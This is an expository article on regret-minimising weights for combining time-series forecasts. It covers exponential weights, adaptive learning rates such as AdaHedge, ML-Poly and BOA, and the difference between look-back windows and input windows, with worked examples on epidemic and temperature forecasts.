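# Regret-minimising weights for combining time-series forecasts, and how far back they should look

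## Combining forecasts, regret, and the different windows

Forecast combination merges several predictions of the same quantity into one. The predictions may come from statistical models, people or computer systems. Any such source is called a *forecaster*, or often an "expert" in the machine-learning literature. The simplest combination is the plain average. Other rules give each forecaster a weight and update the weights as results come in, so that forecasters with small errors count for more. One family of these rules has proven limits on how far the combination can fall behind the best forecaster in the pool. On real data, though, simple averages have been hard to beat for decades. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reaches this conclusion after reviewing more than fifty years of work. When learned weights are worth the extra effort, and how much past data they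 should use, are therefore open practical questions.

### One round of forecasting

Take ten models that forecast daily COVID-19 cases in the United States, the pool that Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, put together. Some of the ten simulate how infection passes between people; others fit a growth curve or extend the last few days. A model that does well while cases climb may do badly after the peak, and nobody knows beforehand when the peak will come. In the textbook version of the problem, every day runs the same way:

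1. Each model produces a forecast of tomorrow's count.
2. The rule takes a weighted average of the ten, using its current weights, and issues that number.
3. The actual count arrives.
4. A scoring formula turns each forecast's miss into a number, the *loss*. Lower is better.
5. The rule raises the weights of forecasters with small losses relative to the rest, and the next round begins.

The loss can be the absolute error, the squared error or, for forecasts given as ranges or probabilities, a score that penalises both vagueness and misses. Proofs usually require losses between 0 and 1. Dividing the loss by a known maximum keeps it in that range, but for case counts in a new wave the maximum has to be guessed.

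The weighted average in step 2 is a *convex combination*: no weight is negative, and the weights sum to one. With $N$ forecasters, where forecaster $i$ predicts $f_{i,t}$ in round $t$ and has weight $w_{i,t}$, the combined forecast is

$$\hat y_t=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{i,t}\,f_{i,t},\qquad w_{i,t}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{i,t}=1.$$

A convex combination always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts in the pool. If all ten models overshoot, so does every convex combination of them. Some older methods fit the weights by regression and allow negative weights, so the combined forecast can fall outside that range, but these methods have more quantities to estimate.

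### Regret, and what it leaves out

*Regret* is the combination's total loss minus the total loss of a stated comparator. The usual comparator is the single forecaster with the lowest total loss in hindsight. Writing $\ell$ for the loss and $y_t$ for the outcome, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\hat y_t,y_t)\;-\;\min_{1\le i\le N}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(f_{i,t},y_t).$$

Because the minimum is outside the sum, the comparator is a single forecaster, chosen in hindsight and used for the whole period. If the combination's losses over thirty days add up to 530 and the best model's to 500, the regret is 30, or one unit a day. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the regret per day shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the combination does about as well per day as the best single model.

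The combined forecast is judged against the pool of forecasts because an absolute standard would need assumptions about the series, and the theory makes none about where the outcomes come from. If the outcomes were fair coin tosses, no rule could expect to call more than half of them correctly, so none could promise a small total error. Blum and Mansour's *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* motivates this comparison with a client who buys a sophisticated algorithm and then complains that some simple policy would have done much better.

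Blum and Mansour show that no rule can guarantee low regret against the best *sequence* of choices, which picks the best forecaster each day. Let losses lie between 0 and 1, and let the rule's loss be the weighted average of the forecasters' losses. Each day an adversary looks at the weights, gives loss 0 to the forecaster with the smallest weight and gives loss 1 to all the others. With $N$ forecasters the smallest weight is at most $1/N$, so the rule loses at least $1-1/N$ that day, while the best sequence loses nothing. After $T$ days the regret is at least $T(1-1/N)$, which is $0.9\,T$ for ten forecasters. A useful guarantee therefore needs a simpler comparator, such as one fixed forecaster.

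A rule can have low regret and still produce terrible forecasts. Suppose the true count is 100,000 cases every day and the ten models predict between 140,000 and 200,000. A rule that puts all its weight on the lowest model from the first day has zero regret but misses by 40,000 cases daily. Adding a good model to this pool could improve the forecasts and still raise the regret, because the comparator could improve by more than the forecasts do.

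The error can also go in the other direction, because a combination can beat all its members, which makes its regret negative. Suppose the outcome is 100,000, the two forecasts are 90,000 and 120,000, and their weights are two thirds and one third. The combined forecast is exactly right, so its loss is 0. With errors measured in thousands, the squared errors of the two forecasts are 100 and 400, and their weighted average is 200. Squared error is a *convex* loss, meaning that the loss of an average forecast is never larger than the average of the losses. Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, first bounded the weighted average of the losses, then used convexity to get the same bound for the loss of the averaged forecast.

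That step is valid, but it ignores the benefit of errors that cancel. The plain average also gets that benefit, without learning any weights. So a proof that a rule nearly matches the best single forecaster doesn't show whether the rule beats the plain average, unless the pool includes the plain average as an eleventh forecaster.

### Two lines of work

Combining is older than either theory. In 1906 Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the true weight. The modern literature dates from 1969, when Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. In their paper, which Granger reprinted in 2001 as *The Combination of Forecasts*, they object to choosing the better forecast and discarding the other, arguing that the discarded one nearly always holds some useful independent information. It may draw on variables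 that the first leaves out, or assume a different relationship between the same variables. They set the weights from past errors and found that the combined forecast could have a lower mean squared error than either original.

Bates and Granger already worried about how far back to look. Wang and colleagues set out the five weighting schemes from that paper in a form that covers any number of forecasters. In the simplest, let $S_i$ be the sum of forecaster $i$'s squared errors over the last $W$ periods. Then

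$$w_i=\frac{1/S_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}1/S_j}.$$

Two forecasters with sums of 100 and 300 get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Errors older than $W$ periods have no influence. Another of the five schemes replaces this cut-off with *discounting*, which gives older errors geometrically smaller influence. Two more estimate the correlations between the forecasters' errors, one over a rolling window and one with discounting. The fifth smooths the weights from one period to the next.

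Research on regret began in the 1950s with work by James Hannan, David Blackwell and others on repeated decisions and games. Blum and Mansour credit Hannan with the first algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Computer scientists returned to the problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth devised a weighted vote for yes-or-no predictions that shrinks a forecaster's weight by a constant factor after every mistake, and Vladimir Vovk developed methods for broad classes of loss functions. Freund and Schapire then extended the weighted vote to any bounded loss in an algorithm called Hedge. They illustrate it with a gambler who lets his friends bet for him and splits each race's stake among them according to how well they have done so far.

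The classical derivation of optimal weights in the Bates and Granger tradition assumes that forecasts have no systematic bias and that their error variances stay stable over time. The goal is a combination that beats every forecaster in the pool. Research on regret drops those assumptions, and its goal is only to nearly match the best forecaster. An early link between the two approaches is Foster and Vohra's *A Randomization Rule for Selecting Forecasts* (1993), which proposed a randomised way of selecting or combining forecasts that needs no assumption about the distribution of the event or the forecasters' errors.

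### Two windows that share a name

The term "look-back window" has two meanings in the forecasting literature, and they are easy to confuse because both are lengths of past time.

One meaning is the stretch of past losses from which a rule computes the weights, the *look-back window* proper, of length $W$. Van Eijk and Ghosh (2025), in *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses*, use "look-back time horizon" in nearly this sense, for the past outcomes and analysts' revenue forecasts on which they estimate the weights. They say it is common to use at least two thirds of the record.

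The other meaning is the stretch of past data that a forecaster takes as input or is fitted to. Papers on neural networks for forecasting often call this the look-back window too, but *input window* is clearer.

The input window and the look-back window $W$ can vary independently. An epidemic model can learn its parameters from eighty days of cases and still get its weight from its errors over the last ten. Someone combining financial analysts' forecasts cannot control the analysts' input windows, and often does not know them, but can choose $W$ freely. Shortening the input window changes the forecasts themselves, while shortening the look-back window changes only how they are combined. The distinction is less clear when the pool consists of a single model fitted on several input windows. The weights then amount to a choice of input window, and $W$ governs how quickly that choice can change.

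If a study changes both windows together, we can't tell which one mattered. Karami and colleagues, for example, used the same calibration window to fit the models and to set the weights. It was ten days long in one design and grew from thirty to eighty days in the other. If a combination does better with sixty days than with ten, the longer window may have produced better-fitted models, which would help any combination, or it may have produced better weights. Separating these effects takes four runs, with models fitted on ten or sixty days and each paired with weights from ten or sixty days. A shared window provides only the two runs in which the lengths match.

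The plain average offers a partial check. It has no look-back window for choosing weights, so if its loss falls as the shared window grows, the models must have improved. Only an improvement over the plain average *of the same fitted models* can count in favour of the weights. Even that gap depends on the input window, since better-fitted models may also resemble one another more.

### Which losses the rule can see

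Step 4 of the round scored all ten models. This is called *full information* because the rule receives every forecaster's loss after each outcome. Under *bandit feedback*, it receives only the loss of the forecaster it chose. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), where a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays. Blum and Mansour give the example of a commuter who finds out how long today's drive to work took, but not how long other routes would have taken.

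Ordinary forecasting is a full-information problem. Once the health department has published Tuesday's count, anyone who kept the ten forecasts can score all of them, including one from a model whose weight had fallen to a thousandth. Bandit feedback would arise if each forecast cost money and the budget covered only one a day. The distinction matters because some applied work borrows rules from the bandit problem for data where every loss is available. Karami and colleagues do this even though they describe their own setting as full information.

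Even with full information, losses can arrive late. Forecasts ten days ahead take ten days to score, so on day 40 the newest forecast with a known loss is from day 30. A look-back window of ten rounds covers the forecasts issued on days 21 to 30, so the weights may reflect a phase of the epidemic that is already over. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026), in *From Many Models, One*, include this delay in their definitions for economic forecasting. But their regret bounds assume that all earlier losses are known, as they are when forecasting one step ahead, and they note that longer horizons would need a separate analysis.

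### What proofs, back-tests and large comparisons can establish

A regret proof can cover every possible sequence of outcomes. Helmbold, Haussler and colleagues (1995) analysed the combination of yes-or-no predictions with no assumption about how the sequence arises, and compared the result with the best forecaster on that same sequence. Such a guarantee would hold through an unforeseen new variant or change in testing policy. But it limits only the worst-case regret. Real series are rarely as difficult as those set by an adversary who attacks the smallest weight every day, and two rules with the same worst-case limit can perform quite differently on actual data.

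A back-test replays a past period as if it were unfolding and gives actual numbers, in cases or megawatts, but only for one pool of forecasts and one period. Consecutive days of an epidemic wave resemble each other, so a hundred days of forecasts provide much less evidence than a hundred separate trials would. Someone who tries six window lengths and reports the best will also tend to overstate how well that length would have performed for a user who had to pick it in advance. The choice of which series to test can also bias the results. Wang and colleagues point out that the evidence for nonlinear combinations rests on fewer than ten time series, "possibly hand-picked to lead to this result".

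Testing across many series remedies that last weakness. The first forecasting competition run by Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon, with results published in 1982, used 1,001 series, and the simple average did better than the individual methods. With that many series, a lucky match between one rule and one stretch of data hardly affects the overall result. But the finding may not apply to a new series that differs from those in the test, and an average over a thousand series can hide a group, perhaps the unstable ones, on which learned weights would have done better than the simple average.

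## Exponential weights when every forecaster's error is seen

Freund and Schapire's Hedge algorithm, now better known as *exponential weights*, starts every forecaster on the same weight. After each outcome it multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller for a larger loss, then divides all the weights by their sum so that they again add up to one. With $\ell_{i,t}$ for the loss of forecaster $i$ in round $t$, the update is

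$$w_{i,t+1}=\frac{w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{j,t}}}.$$

The positive number $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, which sets how strongly a difference in loss moves the weights. Repeating the update from the first round gives a closed form:

$$w_{i,t+1}=\frac{e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{-\eta L_{j,t}}},\qquad L_{i,t}=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\ell_{i,s}.$$

This function is the softmax, applied to the total losses times $-\eta$. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) point out in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* that it includes Bayes' rule as a special case. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome, and $\eta=1$, the weights are the forecasters' posterior probabilities.

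Take three forecasters, A, B and C, and let $\eta=1$.

| Round | Losses (A, B, C) | Totals so far | Weights for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.46, 0.34, 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7, 1.6 | 0.51, 0.35, 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9, 2.1 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.13 |

A and B finish with the same weight because both totals are 0.9. A was getting worse and B was getting better, but the order of past losses doesn't affect the weights. C's total is 1.2 higher, so its weight is smaller by a factor of $e^{1.2}$, about 3.3. Adding the same amount to all three losses in a round would leave the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between totals.

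If the rule's loss in each round is the average of the three forecasters' losses, weighted by the weights set before that round, its total loss is 1.25. The best forecaster's total is 0.9, so the regret is 0.35. Equal weights would have given a total loss of 1.30.

### Why the regret stays small

The proof tracks the sum of the weights before normalisation, $\Phi_t=\sum_i e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}$, which starts at $\Phi_0=N$. All losses lie between 0 and 1. Let $h_t=\sum_i w_{i,t}\ell_{i,t}$ be the weighted average loss in round $t$, $H_T$ its total over $T$ rounds, and $L^*_T$ the total loss of the best forecaster.

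1. The sum cannot fall below any one of its terms, and the best forecaster contributes the largest term. So $\Phi_T\ge e^{-\eta L^*_T}$.
2. In each round the sum shrinks by the factor $\Phi_t/\Phi_{t-1}=\sum_i w_{i,t}e^{-\eta\ell_{i,t}}$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, limits this factor to at most $e^{-\eta h_t+\eta^2/8}$. If the rule has a large loss, the sum must therefore shrink a lot.
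3. Multiplying these factors over all rounds gives $\Phi_T\le N e^{-\eta H_T+\eta^2T/8}$.
4. The floor from step 1 lies below the ceiling from step 3. Taking logarithms, dividing by $\eta$ and rearranging gives

$$H_T-L^*_T\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

For a convex loss the averaged forecast loses at most $h_t$, so its regret obeys the same limit. The first term is the cost of starting without knowing who is good, and a high rate makes it small. The second is the cost of reacting to differences that may reverse, and a low rate makes it small. The two are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, where the bound becomes

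$$R_T\le\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

With ten forecasters and 100 rounds, the rate is 0.43 and the bound is about 10.7, or 0.107 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107, or 0.0107 per round. The number of forecasters matters much less, since going from ten to a hundred multiplies the bound by only $\sqrt2$.

Textbook versions often end with a worse constant. Singla (2022), in *Online Learning for Full and Partial Feedback*, replaces Hoeffding's lemma with the simpler inequality $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$ and gets a regret bound of $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$, exactly twice what the lemma gives. But this inequality requires only that losses be non-negative, with no upper limit, and Exp3, the version for bandit feedback, depends on that.

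The sharper constant cannot be improved for exponential weights. In *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) constructed a sequence of losses that forces a regret of $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, in the limit of large $T$, for any even number of forecasters $N$ and any fixed or decreasing learning rate. For odd $N$, their bound is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-1/N^2}$, which is 0.94 for three forecasters.

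Their adversary first splits the forecasters into two teams. One team loses 0 while the other loses 1, then the roles swap, and this repeats. Just before each swap, the rule gives slightly more weight to the team that is about to lose 1. Over two rounds every forecaster loses 1 and the rule loses about $1+\eta/4$, an excess of $\eta/8$ a round, which accounts for the second term of the bound. For the last $T^{3/4}$ rounds or so, the adversary lets one forecaster win every time. The rule starts this stretch from equal weights and loses about $\ln N/\eta$ before it has moved most of its weight to that forecaster, which accounts for the first term. Even a rule whose $\eta$ varies arbitrarily or randomly from round to round can't get its regret below two thirds of the same figure.

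Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2026) combine temperature forecasts at the French weather service. In *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*, they call the adversarial setting too pessimistic for temperature, since the atmosphere does not react to forecasts. They add that the learning rate from the worst-case formula may therefore be too cautious.

### Squared error has no ceiling

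Squared error has no natural upper limit, and a single bad day can produce a loss a hundred times the usual one. If the user divides every loss by a known ceiling $M$, the bound in the original units is

$$R_T\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta M^2T}{8},$$

with the best rate at $\eta=\frac1M\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ and a regret of at most $M\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. Multiplying all losses by a constant has exactly the same effect on the weights as multiplying $\eta$ by it, so anyone who picks a scale is also picking a learning rate.

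Setting the ceiling $M$ cautiously high makes the weights adapt very slowly. Suppose ten temperature models could in principle miss by up to 10 degrees, so $M=100$ square degrees, and $T=100$ days. The formula gives $\eta=0.0043$. If one model's squared error is lower than another's by one square degree a day, its weight after 100 days is only $e^{0.43}$, or about 1.5, times as large. The combination is still close to the plain average. The guarantee is also weak, since it limits total regret only to 1,073 square degrees, or more than 10 a day.

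The ceiling $M$ can be somewhat lower than this suggests, because a shift common to all forecasters' losses cancels out of the weights. $M$ only has to cover the largest gap between two forecasters' losses *in the same round*, so a day on which every model misses by about 10 degrees need not raise it. The user still has to guess that gap in advance, and if the gap in a later round exceeds the guess, the step that uses Hoeffding's lemma fails for that round.

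Rescaling each round separately, for example by dividing the day's losses by the largest of them, avoids the guess but discards how large the errors were on one day compared with another. Suppose that A loses 1 and B loses 2 on each of nine days, and that A loses 100 and B loses 10 on one bad day. The raw totals are 109 for A and 28 for B. Dividing every loss by 100 and using $\eta=1$ gives B a weight of 0.69. Dividing by each day's maximum instead gives totals of 5.5 for A and 9.1 for B, so A gets a weight of 0.97 even though its total squared error is almost four times as large.

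The regret theorem still holds after such rescaling, but only for the rescaled losses, so the "best forecaster" is the one that does best in relative terms on a typical day. That may be a sensible target for an epidemic, where case counts grow a hundredfold and the peak would otherwise dominate the total loss, but it is a poor one for a user who mainly wants to avoid large misses. Stretching each day's losses so that the best forecaster gets 0 and the worst gets 1 is more drastic, because a day with losses from 1.00 to 1.01 then counts as much as a day with losses from 1 to 100.

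De Rooij and colleagues proved that the weights from their rule, AdaHedge, stay the same if all losses are multiplied by one positive constant, or if the same amount is added to every forecaster's loss in a given round. The user therefore does not need to set a ceiling on the losses or rescale them. The theorem requires a single scale for the whole series, so it does not cover changing the scale every day.

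### Losses that reward averaging

The lower bound counts the rule's loss as the weighted average of the forecasters' losses, which leaves out the benefit of errors that cancel. For squared error, an identity that Pfitzner and colleagues use gives the exact size of that benefit:

$$(\hat y_t-y_t)^2=\sum_i w_{i,t}(f_{i,t}-y_t)^2-\sum_i w_{i,t}(f_{i,t}-\hat y_t)^2.$$

The last sum measures how much the forecasts disagree. In the earlier example with forecasts of 90,000 and 120,000 cases, it equals the average squared error, so the combined forecast's squared error is zero.

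This benefit can cancel the $\eta T/8$ term completely. Define the *mix loss* of a round as

$$m_t=-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_i w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{i,t}}.$$

The mix loss $m_t$ is the logarithm of the shrinkage factor from the proof, divided by $-\eta$. Over $T$ rounds, the mix losses sum to at most $L^*_T+\ln N/\eta$, and the second term does not grow with $T$. The proof needed Hoeffding's lemma only because $h_t$ can exceed $m_t$, by up to $\eta/8$ a round. If the combined forecast's loss is at most $m_t$ in every round, its regret is at most $\ln N/\eta$ for every $T$.

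Vovk's term for a loss that allows this is *mixable*. As Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, define it, a loss is $\gamma$-mixable if, for any weights and any set of predictions, some single prediction loses no more than the mix loss at rate $\gamma$, whatever the outcome turns out to be. A stricter property is *exp-concavity*, which requires $e^{-\gamma\ell(\hat y,y)}$ to be a concave function of the forecast $\hat y$. In that case the ordinary weighted average is already a good enough prediction. Either way the guarantee is

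$$R_T\le\frac{\ln N}{\gamma}.$$

Squared error qualifies if the errors are bounded. Differentiating $e^{-\gamma(\hat y-y)^2}$ twice shows that it is concave wherever the error is at most $1/\sqrt{2\gamma}$. If errors never exceed $D$, then $\gamma=1/(2D^2)$ works and the regret is at most $2D^2\ln N$. For ten forecasters and errors of at most 1, this bound is about 4.6, regardless of the number of rounds. Vovk's aggregating algorithm, which combines the forecasts by a less obvious formula than the weighted average, has a bound a quarter as large.

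A ceiling is therefore still needed, now in the form of $D$, which must cover the worst error. If forecasts can miss by 10 degrees, the lifetime regret could be 460 square degrees. Absolute error lacks the advantage of squared error because it has no curvature to exploit when all forecasts lie on the same side of the outcome. The absolute error of the average then equals the average of the absolute errors.

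### Competing with the best fixed combination

All these guarantees compare the rule with the best single forecaster, which can be a low standard. Suppose one model is always 2 degrees too warm and another always 1 degree too cold. Their squared errors are 4 and 1, so exponential weights with $\eta=0.1$ gives the cold model over 99% of the weight after 20 days. The regret is small, but the forecast is still wrong by almost 1 degree every day from then on. A fixed mixture of one third warm and two thirds cold would have had no error.

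The *gradient version* aims at such mixtures. It replaces each forecaster's loss with its forecast multiplied by the slope of the loss at the *combined* forecast. For squared error the substitute loss is

$$\tilde\ell_{i,t}=2(\hat y_t-y_t)\,f_{i,t}.$$

When the combination is too warm, the slope is positive and the warmer forecasters lose weight; they gain weight when it is too cold. So a forecaster gains weight by pulling the combination in the right direction, even if its own forecast is far off. In the two-model example with $\eta=0.1$, the warm model's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36 over three rounds and settles at one third, where the combined error and the slope are both zero.

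The guarantee follows from convexity. A convex curve lies above each of its tangents, so for any fixed weights $q$ that are non-negative and sum to one,

$$\ell(\hat y_t,y_t)-\ell\Big(\sum_i q_if_{i,t},\,y_t\Big)\;\le\;\sum_i w_{i,t}\tilde\ell_{i,t}-\sum_i q_i\tilde\ell_{i,t}.$$

The right-hand side is the regret of ordinary exponential weights on the substitute losses, measured against a mixture. A weighted average of the forecasters' total losses can't be smaller than the smallest total, so the earlier proof covers every mixture. If the substitute losses lie between $-M$ and $M$, the regret against the best fixed combination is at most $M\sqrt{2T\ln N}$, with $\eta=\frac1M\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$. The substitute losses are linear, so this argument can't use curvature, and the guarantee grows with $\sqrt T$ again. The method also works for absolute error, whose slope is $+1$ or $-1$.

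The plain average is one of these fixed combinations, so the gradient version, unlike the ordinary version, has a guarantee against equal weights even if the plain average isn't in the pool. This guarantee is better than the general one. In the bounds in *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation* (Wintenberger, 2014), the start-up term is the relative entropy between the comparator's weights and the starting weights, divided by $\eta$, instead of $\ln N/\eta$. Relative entropy measures how far apart two sets of weights are, so for a rule that starts from equal weights, it is zero when the comparator is the plain average, and only the term proportional to $\eta$ remains. A small enough $\eta$ therefore limits how much a user can lose by learning weights. It doesn't guarantee a gain, and Pfitzner and colleagues warn that the gradient version may not improve forecasts in practice,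 although its comparator is at least as good as the best single forecaster.

### Rates that are too high or too low

The weights approach the plain average as $\eta$ approaches zero. As $\eta$ grows without limit, the rule becomes *follow the leader*, which puts all the weight on the forecaster with the lowest total loss so far. In the three-forecaster example, $\eta=0.01$ gives final weights of 0.335, 0.335 and 0.331. With $\eta=10$, A has 98% of the weight after two rounds, just before its loss jumps to 0.6.

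De Rooij and colleagues show how much the best learning rate depends on the data, using artificial series with two forecasters and 1,000 rounds. In the first series, the forecasters have losses of ½ and 0 in the first round, then take turns incurring a loss of 1, starting with the second forecaster. The current leader therefore always does worse in the next round, and follow the leader ends with a regret of about 500, while rates below about 0.01 leave almost none. The second series changes only the opening, so that the second forecaster gets far enough ahead never to lose the lead. Follow the leader then has a regret of ½, and rates near 1 do badly. In the third series, the second forecaster pulls ahead slowly and ends with a total loss of 492 against 508, and $\eta=1$ performs very well. The worst-case formula gives a rate of 0.0745, which assigns the second forecaster a weight of only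 0.77 after 1,000 rounds, despite its lead of 16.

No fixed rate suits all three series, and the worst-case formula needs $T$ and the loss range, which a working forecaster seldom knows.

### Setting one rate as the data arrive

The oldest remedy is the *doubling trick*, which runs the rule in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... rounds. At the start of each block, the rule resets the weights to equal and uses the best rate for the block's length, $\sqrt{8\ln N/2^m}$ for a block of $2^m$ rounds. Adding up the block bounds gives a total regret bound at most $\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt2-1}\approx3.4$ times the bound for known $T$. The same idea handles an unknown range, by doubling the assumed ceiling whenever a loss exceeds it. The drawback is that every restart discards all that the rule has learned.

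A *decreasing rate* avoids restarts. With $\eta_t=\sqrt{8\ln N/t}$, the weights in round $t$ are proportional to $e^{-\eta_tL_{i,t-1}}$. The new rate must apply to the whole cumulative loss, because multiplying the weights round by round gives a different answer when $\eta$ changes. De Rooij and colleagues shorten the analysis with the lemma that, when the rate never rises, the total mix loss is no larger than it would have been with the final rate from the start. The start-up term is then $\ln N/\eta_T$, the reaction term is the sum of the $\eta_t/8$, and their sum is at most 1.5 times the bound for known $T$.

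That schedule depends only on the calendar. Pfitzner and colleagues instead use one from Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz that also learns the scale:

$$\eta_t=\min\left\{\frac1{B_{t-1}},\;C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{V_{t-1}}}\right\}.$$

Here $B_{t-1}$ is the smallest power of two that is at least as large as every gap between forecasters' losses so far, $V_{t-1}$ is the running sum of the variance of the losses under the current weights, and $C$ is a fixed constant. The rate falls quickly only if the forecasters' losses differ.

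*AdaHedge* goes one step further and measures the reaction cost directly. De Rooij and colleagues call the difference $\delta_t=h_t-m_t$ the *mixability gap*. The proof for a fixed rate replaces it with its worst value, $\eta/8$, but the rule can compute the true value after each round. With $\Delta_{t-1}$ for the sum of the gaps so far, AdaHedge sets

$$\eta_t=\frac{\ln N}{\Delta_{t-1}},$$

which keeps the two costs in balance. It starts with an infinite rate, and the regret is never more than $2\Delta_T$. The gap is small when the forecasters have similar losses or when one of them already holds nearly all the weight, so easy data keep the rate high. An earlier version, in *Adaptive Hedge* (2011), ran at a constant rate until the gaps had used up a budget and then restarted. For losses between 0 and 1 the newer version guarantees

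$$R_T\le2\sqrt{\frac{L^*_T(T-L^*_T)}{T}\ln N}+\frac{16}{3}\ln N+2.$$

For losses on another scale, the bound grows in proportion to the largest gap between forecasters' losses in any one round. The next table compares the proven bounds for ten forecasters with losses between 0 and 1, though actual regret is usually far lower.

| Method | Bound for 100 rounds | Bound for 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
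| Fixed rate, $T$ known | 10.7 | 107 |
| Doubling trick | 36.6 | 366 |
| Decreasing rate $\sqrt{8\ln N/t}$ | 16.1 | 161 |
| AdaHedge, hardest case | 29.5 | 166 |
| AdaHedge, best forecaster averages 0.05 a round | 20.9 | 80 |

On short series, the fixed terms in AdaHedge's guarantee dominate, so the guarantee is worse than that of the simple decreasing learning rate. AdaHedge has the advantage on long series with at least one very good forecaster.

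AdaHedge also has a weakness that the table doesn't show. A few difficult early rounds reduce the rate, which makes the weights more equal. More equal weights make later gaps larger, and those gaps reduce the rate again. De Rooij and colleagues observed this on their second artificial series, where AdaHedge came close to its worst-case regret and follow the leader had almost none. Their remedy, FlipFlop, alternates between an infinite rate and an AdaHedge rate, depending on which has accumulated smaller gaps. Its regret is at most 5.64 times that of follow the leader plus 4.64, and its worst-case bound has the same form as AdaHedge's, with larger constants.

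### A separate rate for each forecaster

A single rate treats a steady forecaster and an erratic one alike. Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, give each forecaster its own rate, based on its past performance relative to the combination. Let $r_{i,t}=h_t-\ell_{i,t}$, which is positive when forecaster $i$ beat the combination's average loss. The regret against forecaster $i$, $R_{i,t}$, is the running sum of these differences, and $V_{i,t}$ is the running sum of their squares. Bounds that depend on $V_{i,t}$ are called *second-order*.

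Their *ML-Poly* uses no exponentials. The weights are

$$w_{i,t+1}=\frac{\eta_{i,t}\max(R_{i,t},0)}{\sum_j\eta_{j,t}\max(R_{j,t},0)},\qquad\eta_{i,t}=\frac1{1+V_{i,t}}.$$

Any forecaster whose total is worse than the combination's gets a weight of exactly zero, though it can return. For losses between 0 and 1, the regret against forecaster $i$ is at most

$$\sqrt{N\,(1+\ln(1+T))\,(1+V_{i,T})}.$$

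The bound depends heavily on $V_{i,T}$. With ten forecasters and 100 rounds, differences of 0.1 a round make $V_{i,T}$ equal to 1 and the bound 10.6. If the differences were as large as possible, the bound would be 75. ML-Poly has no parameter to tune, but its bound grows with $\sqrt N$ rather than the $\sqrt{\ln N}$ of exponential weights, which matters for a large pool. In the same paper, Gaillard and colleagues give a multiplicative rule, Adapt-ML-Prod, whose bound has the better dependence on $N$ but takes longer to prove. Restarts would have been a poor way to tune so many rates, since every forecaster's $V_{i,t}$ could trigger one.

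*Bernstein Online Aggregation*, or BOA, keeps the exponential form and adds a penalty for variability. In Wintenberger's basic version with one fixed rate,

$$w_{i,t+1}\;\propto\;w_{i,t}\,\exp\!\big(\eta r_{i,t}-\eta^2r_{i,t}^2\big).$$

Of two forecasters that match the combination on average, the one that swings between much better and much worse loses more weight. The penalty also makes the proof very short. Whenever $x\ge-\tfrac12$, the inequality $e^{x-x^2}\le1+x$ holds. The weighted average of the $r_{i,t}$ in any round is zero by definition, so the sum of the unnormalised weights can never grow. Comparing that sum with one forecaster's own term gives

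$$R_{i,T}\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\eta\,V_{i,T},$$

provided no forecaster's loss exceeds the combination's by more than $1/(2\eta)$. The number of rounds has gone, and $V_{i,T}$ has taken its place.

The fully adaptive version gives every forecaster its own rate,

$$\eta_{i,t}=\min\left\{\frac1{E_{i,t}},\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{V_{i,t}}}\right\},$$

where $E_{i,t}$ is a power of two above the largest difference seen so far for that forecaster. The weights are proportional to $\eta_{i,t}e^{-\eta_{i,t}\tilde L_{i,t}}$, where $\tilde L_{i,t}$ adds up the penalised differences, with a correction whenever one exceeds the range estimate. The user specifies neither $T$ nor the range. The regret against forecaster $i$ is of order $\sqrt{V_{i,T}\ln N}+E_i\ln N$, with $E_i$ for the final range estimate, apart from factors that grow like $\ln\ln T$, which is only 2.6 after a million rounds. Pfitzner and colleagues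 run a simplified form with $\eta_{i,t}=1/\sqrt{2.2\,V_{i,t}}$.

BOA and ML-Poly both have gradient versions. For squared error, the square of the slope is four times the combination's own loss, so the second-order term and the guaranteed regret are both small when the combination is accurate.

Theorists are still refining these bounds. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) describes recent work on Squint, a related rule that averages over many learning rates as well as over forecasters. One new variant, due to Luo, replaces the forecasters' separate $V_{i,T}$ with a single weighted sum of squared differences that they all share.

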